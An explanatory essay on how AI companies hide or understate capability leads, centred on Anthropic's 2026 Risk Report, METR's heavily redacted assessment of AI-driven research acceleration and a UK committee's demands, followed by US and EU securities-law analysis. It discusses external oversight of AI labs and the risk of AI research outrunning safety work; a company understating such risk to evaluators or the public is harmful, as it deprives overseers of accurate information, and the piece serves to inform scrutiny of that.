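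In May 2016, Google announced that it had been running AI chips it had designed itself in its data centres for more than a year. It said these chips, called tensor processing units, did roughly ten times as much machine-learning work per watt as the alternatives. Google described the work as a "stealthy project" but didn't explain in the announcement why it had waited. It had little reason to hurry, because it wasn't selling the chips and could pay for them out of its advertising profits without attracting new investors. Rivals would need years to design their own chips, and might have started sooner if they had known about Google's.

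Something similar happened with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to write and improve algorithms. When Google announced it in May 2025, the company's data centres had already been using one of its scheduling rules for over a year. The rule freed up an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve had also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Again Google gave no reason for the delay. The reason may have been innocent, since Google announced new mathematical results at the same time and those take a while to check. The gains were small, but this was an early case of AI speeding up a company's AI work without outsiders being able to see it.

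OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. OpenAI did publish GPT-4's test scores, including a result in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. This let customers and investors see how good the model was without revealing to rivals how OpenAI had built it.

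OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. The company said it spent the months before GPT-4's launch on testing and safety work. Whatever the reason for the delay, anyone who judged OpenAI's lead by ChatGPT that winter would have underestimated it.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months before publication. Current and former staff attributed the change to competition, while the company said its teams could still publish and contribute to research. Staff also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that made Gemini look worse than GPT-4. Protecting methods doesn't explain that decision, because rivals could learn little from the work. AI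 companies, like drug developers, can have reasons to hide bad results as well as good ones.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the company made a public statement about its progress. It publishes Risk Reports, which assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. One danger they cover is AI taking over so much research that it advances faster than people can keep it safe.

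In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. It thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and badly framed to show much, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because later tests supported it and there was no news of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field. Readers could not have settled the question themselves because, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that it didn't publish.

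Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report covers February to July and still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison is with how fast the same work would go without AI.

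Anthropic also wrote a private version, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

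The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company was using a doubling as its benchmark. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

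The August statement was accurate but misleading, which makes it closer to a half-truth than an understatement. It matched Anthropic's best guess, so the company wasn't claiming to be slower than it believed. But the statement left out how close that guess was to 2 and how easily the true figure could be higher. A reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.5 would expect a lead over a rival working at the old pace to grow by six months a year. At 1.97, the lead would grow by nearly a year each year.

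Anthropic did acknowledge growing uncertainty about the risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed an unreleased internal model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to sell. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

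Others had tried to estimate the speed-up from public figures. In July, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from the eightfold rise in merged code, though Anthropic had warned that this figure overstated productivity. Kwa concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, because under Redwood Research's formula, doubling staff output with the same computing power makes research only about 1.46 times as fast.

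Many informed outsiders expected less than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. This was partly because they could see only released models. Mowshowitz writes that someone with only that evidence could reasonably believe that Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models' scores don't fit that account, and Anthropic had made its progress look slower than it was just by not publishing them.

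### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR started a much larger investigation at Anthropic on 12 August, two days before the Risk Report came out, and finished on 29 October. The investigation used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included measurements from each stage of training and forecasts for a future model.

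Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. It took no money from the company but accepted free use of Claude, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

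METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index called the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of one devised by the research group Epoch AI. The index is meant to solve a simple problem. Raw scores from different years are hard to compare, because tests become too easy and researchers replace them with harder ones. Epoch's method estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every test, and looks for the values that best explain all the scores at once. In its basic form, it assumes that

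score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points more capable scores 73%, and further gains of 10 points each bring the score to 88%, 95% and 98%. The last gain is as large as the first but adds only three percentage points, so a few wrongly marked answers on an easy test can shift a model's estimated capability a long way. This is a growing problem for METR's estimate because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the company's tests.

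METR measured acceleration by dividing the index's rate of increase since October 2025 by its rate before then. The result depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis.

| Estimate | Anthropic's pace, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
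| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions about task difficulty, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before and 19 since, the pace has increased by a factor of 1.9. But if 12.5 points a year would have been more typical of the earlier period, the true factor is only about 1.5.

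### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR's rough guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

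This guess makes METR's findings easier to reconcile with Anthropic's August statement than the headlines suggest. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in an earlier period, whereas Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. AI then multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, and that help has to be included. If it had made research 10% faster, the total effect of AI is about 1.83, and the total reaches 2 only if the earlier help had made research 20% faster. So even if METR is right that the pace has doubled, Anthropic could have been right that the factor was below 2, though the uncertainty is so large that it could just as easily have been wrong.

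One employee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more experiments. Bot Mutiny reports that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but that researchers saw "signs of life" there.

In informal polls in October, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under Redwood's formula, a literal twelvefold gain would make overall progress about three times as fast, which is the top of the range METR would have found unsurprising. The polls may overstate the gain for the same reasons that the fourfold figure from March may.

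*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found nothing obvious that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This is one of METR's most important conclusions and one of the hardest to assess, because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the assessment's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

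METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, to say whether its own findings depended on them, and to share its main conclusions about risk freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Unlike with Google's chips in 2015, readers know roughly what they are missing.

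Readers still have to trust METR, "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself says. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its overall estimate of 2 is very close to the public index's 1.9, and the range it considered possible is no narrower than the index's. The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have settled how fast Anthropic was progressing, though it may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real.

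Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), who also works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that people were discussing how evaluators could verify AI companies' safety claims before anyone had settled how to measure the risks. Accountants who certify a company's profits rely on a shared definition of profit, but there is no such standard for how close a company is to losing control of its models, so an evaluator's private judgement is hard for other researchers to correct or build on. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's assessment came out, Cotra compared it with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had probably been crossed already.

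Anthropic had explained its position in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It chose to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. When METR's assessment came out, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

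One incident is harder to explain this way. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Rivals might learn something from a detailed breakdown, but they would learn little from a single overall share for safety. A small share could, however, embarrass a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the share was small.

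### The letters from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. If the company refused, he wanted it to justify each redaction by 4 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions, including that AI was behind most of the acceleration. But White wrote that Anthropic could not give the committee the full assessment or the omitted material, because the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White gave this one reason for all the redactions and did not discuss them individually. White accepted that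 the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee whose job was to scrutinise AI. Byrne thought the refusal added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

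The new request removes Anthropic's simplest objection, but the company has some reason to worry about a leak. In 2018, another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Committees can struggle to enforce their requests against a company based abroad. The US Congress has more power over Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants it to issue a subpoena, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested.

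### Which motives fit the evidence?

Trade secrecy is the best explanation for most of the redactions. A rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had run into, and how Anthropic had solved them, could avoid months of failed experiments. Forecasts and overall estimates of algorithmic progress would help a rival less, because they would show how far ahead Anthropic was, or expected to be, but not how to catch up. Hiding them makes sense mainly if Anthropic thinks rivals would respond to a long lead by spending more.

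But by November, Anthropic wasn't trying very hard to look slow. It let METR publish the conclusion that its progress had doubled, probably the part that would most alarm a competitor, and then endorsed it. The published assessment showed that Anthropic was accelerating but left out much of how, just as OpenAI had published GPT-4's results while withholding much of how it was built. This suits a company that is about to sell shares, although it doesn't establish whether the missing details would have mattered to investors.

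Anthropic's concern about speeding up other developers could also be sincere. It is difficult to tell from the redactions, because publishing the missing details would both erode Anthropic's advantage and speed up the whole industry. Sacrifices are better evidence, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January is hard to explain if it cares only about staying ahead. An agreement between companies to slow down would provide a further test, because an inspector would have to check that they had done so and would want the kind of measurements that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. If Anthropic refused to show them even to an inspector sworn to secrecy, its commercial motive would look much stronger than its concern about the race.

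The wording of the August report is more likely due to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy and ordinary caution about a noisy estimate than to either of these motives. Changing "not yet by a factor of 2" to "roughly 2" would have revealed no method and would hardly have helped a rival.

The threshold gave Anthropic an obvious reason to prefer a number below 2. A company that says it has crossed its own warning line can expect questions about why it hasn't done more. The strongest evidence for this motive is that Anthropic told METR it might plausibly be over the line and left that out of the public version. Such behavior would have precedent. In 1997 the accounting researchers Burgstahler and Dichev found that US companies reported surprisingly few small losses and surprisingly many small profits, which suggests that managers just short of a target found ways to reach it.

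Some evidence suggests that Anthropic wasn't planning to deceive anyone. METR had already arrived when Anthropic published the report, and had reviewed the previous one, so Anthropic must have expected it to compare the public and private versions. Anthropic was also evidently willing to publish things that made it look bad. In the same report, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", and admitted that it had left its biological weapons filters off for some contractors for 11 months. However, admitting a mistake may be easier than announcing that a threshold has been crossed, since only the second raises the question of whether to stop.

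Caution is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, and its staff had been criticised in the spring for taking large productivity gains at face value. But a cautious researcher with an estimate just below 2 would normally give a range. If Anthropic thought there was, say, a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2, then it thought "not yet by a factor of 2" had a 40% chance of being wrong, which is high for an unqualified statement. Caution also depends on which mistake a company is more afraid of. Rounding down is the careful choice in an advertisement, but in a document meant to warn people about danger, it is more careful to say that the threshold may already have been crossed.

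Early drafts of the August report would be the most useful evidence for telling these two explanations apart. If the public draft included the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 and somebody removed it after discussing the threshold, caution would not be a good justification. If the authors wrote the sentence only for METR, as part of a longer technical discussion, its absence from the public version would mean much less. Later Risk Reports will also help, because honest estimates near a threshold should fall just above it about as often as just below.

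An expert with no stake in a rival company could read the redacted passages and judge which of them would help someone train a better model. Anthropic could also publish the passages after a delay. A training method loses most of its value once competitors have found it or something better, so if trade secrecy is the real reason, much of the hidden evidence should be safe to release within a year or two.

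## May a company lawfully hide a lead from its investors?

US law usually lets a company keep a technical lead secret from its investors, but the company may not deny the lead or buy shares from people who don't know about it. The leading cases concern copper ore, furnace linings and fuel oil, but the companies had much the same reasons for secrecy as an AI lab with an unannounced breakthrough.

### The rule against securities fraud

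The SEC adopted Rule 10b-5, its main rule against securities fraud, in 1942. The rule prohibits anyone, in connection with buying or selling a security, from running a scheme to defraud, making an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitting a material fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading. It also applies to private companies such as OpenAI.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it significant. Counsel Stack's *Levinson v. Basic Incorporated* traces this test to a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Good news can be as material as bad news. A shareholder who sells too cheaply because a company hid a success has lost money, as has one who paid too much because it hid a failure.

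An honest mistake doesn't break the rule. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that investors suing under it must show an intent to deceive, and in 1980 it held the SEC to the same standard. Most lower courts take that intent to include recklessness. The requirement does little to protect an executive who plays down a lead to fool rivals, because the executive knows that the statement is false and that investors will read it too.

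The rule does not impose a general duty to tell investors everything that matters. A duty to disclose must come from another source, such as a form the company has to file or the company's trading in its own shares.

### Silence and half-truths

The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) gives the clearest recent account of when a company may lawfully stay silent. A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

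An investor, Moab Partners, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to report the threat as a known trend and that its silence was therefore fraud. The Court unanimously held that silence alone was not enough. Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading omissions refers to "statements made", so investors have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

The Court distinguished a pure omission, which is saying nothing, from a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says that he had dessert.

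In the earlier example, the company's released model scores 40 and its internal model scores 60. Publishing the 40 as the released model's score is the first kind of conduct. Telling investors that "our models improved by five points this year, about the same as last year" would be a half-truth if that was true only of the models on sale.

The decision leaves some uncertainty. According to the passage quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, an omission is pure only if the circumstances don't give "any particular meaning to that silence". If a company published its best internal score every quarter for three years and then stopped, its silence might therefore carry meaning. The Court also didn't settle how much a statement has to leave out before it becomes a half-truth.

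A statement that was true when made can also cause problems if it becomes outdated. Suppose a chief executive truthfully says in March that the company has nothing much better than its released model, and its researchers make a breakthrough in June. US courts disagree about whether the company must then update the March statement, although it would have to correct the statement if it found out that it had been false when made. The safest course is to avoid statements that later research could make untrue.

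### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Form S-1 and the SEC's Regulation S-K set out what goes into a registration statement like Anthropic's. The company must describe its business, including its competition and, where material, the status of its efforts to develop new products. It must also list its main risks, explain how it will use the money, and disclose its audited accounts and its managers' pay. Finally, it must discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue or income.

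These trends include favourable ones. If a company has good reason to expect a new training method to cut its costs by more than half next year, it probably has to tell investors about the expected saving, though it doesn't have to explain how the method works. Rivals would still learn that the saving was possible.

Omissions in a registration statement carry stricter liability than omissions elsewhere. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document misstated a material fact, left out something it had to include, or was misleading because of what it left out. They needn't show that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defense.

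However, Section 11 discourages hype much more than understatement. Buyers can recover roughly the difference between what they paid and what the shares were worth when they sued, or what they sold them for if they sold earlier. A buyer who paid $80 a share can claim $30 a share if the company hid a weakness and the price drops to $50, but nothing if it hid a lead and the price rises to $110. A shareholder who sold at $80 loses out from the hidden lead, but Section 11 protects only buyers.

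That shareholder has to rely on Rule 10b-5 and, after *Macquarie*, probably has no case if the company said nothing misleading and didn't trade in its own shares. The SEC can still punish a listed company for failing to report a trend it was required to disclose, but only if the agency finds out about the trend.

Hiding a lead can hurt investors who buy shares if the company also hides a problem that comes with it. For instance, an internal model might be capable enough to trigger a legal restriction, or to require the company, under its own safety policy, to stop training. Buyers who didn't know this could lose money when it came out, and they would have a much better claim than if the company had hidden only the lead.

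Since the 2019 rule change, a company has been able to redact parts of the contracts it attaches as exhibits without asking the SEC first, if those parts are not material and it normally treats them as confidential. It must mark the redactions, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text. A company might be able to redact the price of each chip if investors can see the total commitment elsewhere, but probably not a clause that lets the supplier cancel the whole contract. This right covers only the exhibits. In the prospectus itself, a company protects its secrets by choosing how much detail to give, within the form's requirements.

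The SEC is trying to reduce what companies have to file. In January 2026, it asked for comments on reforming Regulation S-K, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Overhaul of Securities Offering and Public Company Reporting Frameworks* explains that a proposal of 19 May would let companies complete more of Form S-1 by referring to their other filings. WilmerHale's July 2026 *SEC Rulemaking Updates* describes a proposal to let listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Of these changes, half-yearly reporting would probably be the most useful to a company with a hidden lead, because the company could wait about twice as long before it next had to discuss known trends.

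In September 2025 the SEC also said it would no longer delay a company's share offering just because the company's rules send shareholders' claims to private arbitrators instead of the courts. Companies that adopt such rules may face fewer large lawsuits over what they hid.

### Texas Gulf Sulphur and the copper at Timmins

On 12 November 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur finished drilling a test hole near Timmins, Ontario. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), a laboratory found that about 600 feet of the core averaged 1.18% copper and 8.26% zinc, with nearly four ounces of silver per ton. None of the company's expert witnesses had ever seen or heard of a comparable first hole.

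Texas Gulf didn't yet own all the surrounding land, and the land's price would have risen sharply if the owners had known about the result. The company's president ordered the exploration team to keep it secret, even from other directors. The team concealed the hole and deliberately drilled another where it expected to find nothing.

Some of the company's staff bought its shares while it was buying land. Before the discovery, they and the people they had allegedly tipped off owned 1,135 shares. By the end of March 1964, they owned 8,235, plus options to buy 12,300 more. In February, the company had also granted share options to 26 officers and employees, including several who knew about the hole. The committee that approved the grants had not heard about it.

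By early April, the company had most of the land it wanted and was drilling again. Rumours spread, and on Saturday 11 April two New York newspapers reported a rich strike. On Sunday the company issued a press release that called the reported figures for the size and grade of the ore "without factual basis" and said that recent drilling had given only "preliminary indications that more drilling would be required". According to the SEC's experts, the company had already found between 6.2 and 8.3 million tons of ore. The company's experts thought it was too early to tell. On Thursday the company announced a strike of at least 25 million tons.

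The shares closed at about $30 on the Friday before the press release and slipped to $29.38 by Wednesday. They closed at $36.38 on the day of the announcement and reached $58.25 a month later, nearly twice what investors who sold on Wednesday had received.

The court did not object to the secrecy itself. It wrote that delaying the news had served "a valuable corporate purpose" and that managers could generally use their business judgment to decide when to publish. But anyone who knew the secret had to disclose it to the public or stay out of the market. Since the company needed secrecy to buy the land, its insiders should not have traded. Top managers also should not have accepted options without sharing the news with the directors who granted them.

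The insiders argued that one drill hole didn't prove there was a mine. The court answered that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so even a modest chance of a huge mine could be material. The insiders' own purchases were good evidence that they considered it material.

The press release was a harder question, which the court sent back to the trial judge. Twenty shareholders then testified that they had sold because of the release, while twelve had kept their shares or bought more. In the Southern District of New York's *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1970), the judge found the release misleading and held that the company had broken Rule 10b-5. He wrote that a company that chooses to answer rumours must give a true picture, including the basic facts it knows.

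The penalties in the SEC's case were mild. The judge refused to issue an injunction against the company because it was unlikely to repeat its conduct. He ordered insiders to give up their profits, including $41,794.92 from the geologist Kenneth Darke's own trades. Private lawsuits were a bigger threat to the company, with 49 pending in New York by 1966. In a shareholder suit, a court in Utah had already called the release intentionally deceptive. On appeal, the Tenth Circuit's *Mitchell v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1971) noted that a release can mislead through "half truths, omissions or absence of full candor".

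Two of the appeal judges thought the 1968 decision asked too much of managers. They defended the press release as accurate on what the company then knew, and doubted that investors could have made sense of raw drilling results. They also worried that people would accuse large companies with research departments of concealment for keeping a promising result quiet, or of hype for publishing one that later came to nothing.

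An AI company is in a similar position when a new method works in small trials but might fail in a full training run. The majority's answer was to publish the facts without drawing conclusions. That would satisfy investors, but in AI the facts are often what rivals most want to know. The company at Timmins had nearly finished buying land before it had to say anything, whereas a training method is worth hiding for as long as nobody else has it.

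### Basic and the merger it denied

The Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988) is about a plain denial. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the 14 months since the first denial sued for the money they had missed.

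Basic argued that merger talks weren't material until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal, because earlier talks so often fail. The Court rejected this, quoting a lower court's remark that such a rule "assumes that investors are nitwits" who can't understand that a deal might collapse. It adopted the test from *Texas Gulf Sulphur*, which weighs the probability of a merger and its magnitude. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations between top managers. Magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price.

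For an AI breakthrough, the equivalent evidence would be what the company did after learning of it. A company that cancelled a chip order or moved half its researchers to the new method would struggle to argue that it thought the result was too uncertain to matter.

Basic's supporters also argued that secrecy often helps shareholders, since publicity can scare off a buyer or start a bidding war. The Court replied that this might justify saying nothing, but did not affect whether the talks mattered to investors. It said only Congress could make an exception for cases where honesty was bad for business. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that denies a breakthrough to keep it from rivals, however much the secret is worth to its shareholders.

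The Court did offer companies a way to keep a secret without lying. They can say "no comment", which is generally equivalent to silence and therefore lawful. But if a company denies false rumours and says "no comment" to true ones, listeners soon learn to read "no comment" as a yes. To prevent this, the company has to say "no comment" to false rumours too, which means letting some damaging ones stand.

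The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the new test, without deciding whether Basic had broken the law. Its ruling also made such cases much easier to bring. Because a busy stock market absorbs public statements into the share price, courts may presume that people who traded at that price relied on those statements. Thousands of shareholders can then sue together without each proving that they read the denial. Shares in a private company have no such market price, so investors normally have to show that they relied on what the company said.

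### One secret breakthrough, handled seven ways

Suppose that Larkfield, a fictional private AI company worth $200 billion, finds a way to train equally good models with a fifth of the chips. The method has worked only in small trials so far. Larkfield's researchers think it has a 60% chance of working at full scale. If it does, the company would be worth $300 billion.

The breakthrough has a 60% chance of being worth $100 billion, so its expected value is $60 billion. That is 30% of Larkfield's value and almost certainly material. For a company worth $4 trillion, it would be only 1.5%, and the company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it was immaterial. Courts weigh probability against magnitude but don't multiply them like this, and there is no fixed percentage above which a fact becomes material.

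| What Larkfield does | Is it lawful? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | Yes | It has no general duty to tell investors |
| Answers every question about research with "no comment" | Yes | This is equivalent to silence |
| Tells a reporter that it has found no way to cut training costs | No | This is an untrue statement of a material fact |
| Tells investors that each of its models has cost more to train than the last, so it will need more money | Probably not | This is true, but hides the fact that the next model may cost far less |
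| Sells new shares to a few private investors without mentioning the method | Doubtful, but with little risk of damages | A company selling its own shares should be candid with buyers, but these buyers got a bargain |
| Sells new shares to the public without mentioning the method or its likely effect on costs | Probably not | The registration statement must cover favourable trends that are reasonably likely to be material |
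| Buys back employees' shares at the old price without telling them | No | It is using the secret against the people it buys from |

The share sales are the least certain cases. At a 60% likelihood, a court might think that the saving was "reasonably likely", or it might accept that nobody can forecast costs from small trials. Existing owners lose the most when a company sells shares too cheaply, but they would normally have to rely on the law on directors' duties, which gives directors wide freedom to accept a lower share price to keep a secret.

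The buyback is the clearest case in which a company can't lawfully hide a lead. If Larkfield buys 1% of its shares from employees for $2 billion and the method works, those shares will be worth $3 billion, and the employees will have lost $1 billion to their employer. In 2011 the SEC brought a case of this kind against Stiefel Laboratories, a private skincare company, alleging that it had bought back shares from employees and others at low valuations without disclosing much higher offers from outside investors and, later, talks to sell the company. The SEC put the sellers' losses at more than $110 million.

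Larkfield could tell the employees about the method in confidence before they decide whether to sell. That is practical if they are researchers who already know, but riskier if there are 3,000 of them. A listed company buying shares on the stock exchange can't privately inform the sellers, so it has to publish the news or postpone the buyback.

Employees of AI companies often sell to outside investors instead, but the sale may be just as unfair if those investors have seen confidential evidence of the breakthrough and the employees haven't. The company that arranged the sale could then share the blame.

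### Europe's duty to publish

The European Union and the United Kingdom, by contrast, require a company to publish inside information about itself as soon as possible, as HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR* notes. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The duty applies to companies that have chosen to have their shares or bonds traded on markets there, so it doesn't cover a private company like Larkfield or one listed only in New York.

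European law also treats uncertain events differently. In a 2012 case about the early departure of the carmaker Daimler's chief executive, the EU's highest court held that a future event counts as inside information only if there is a realistic prospect that it will happen, however large its possible effect on the share price. A 5% chance of tripling a company's value could well be material under the American test, but that prospect alone probably wouldn't count in the EU. The trial results that created the prospect already exist, though, so they could be inside information in their own right.

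Chambers' *ESMA Consults on Revised MAR Guidelines Ahead of Listing Act Disclosure Reforms* lists three conditions that a company had to meet to delay publication in the EU before June 2026: immediate disclosure was likely to harm the company's legitimate interests, the delay was not likely to mislead the public, and the company could keep the information confidential. The UK kept the same conditions when it left the EU.

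Protecting an invention can be a legitimate interest. In 2016 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, gave the example of a company whose intellectual property rights would be at risk if it announced a new product or invention immediately. An AI company could therefore often delay news of a breakthrough in Europe too, but unlike an American company with no duty to speak, it would need a reason. Jones Day's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026) points out that companies must be able to justify a delay to regulators on request.

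The EU relaxed its disclosure rules on 5 June 2026. When a process has several stages, as a merger does, companies now have to publish only the final event, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026). Euronext, which runs several European stock exchanges, warns that the earlier stages can still be inside information, in which case people who know about them can't trade. The change is harder to apply to research than to a merger. A board's vote to approve a deal is an obvious final event, but a training method may work in a small trial, then in a larger one, then in a finished model, and a company that wanted to delay disclosure would have reason to call each of these an intermediate step.

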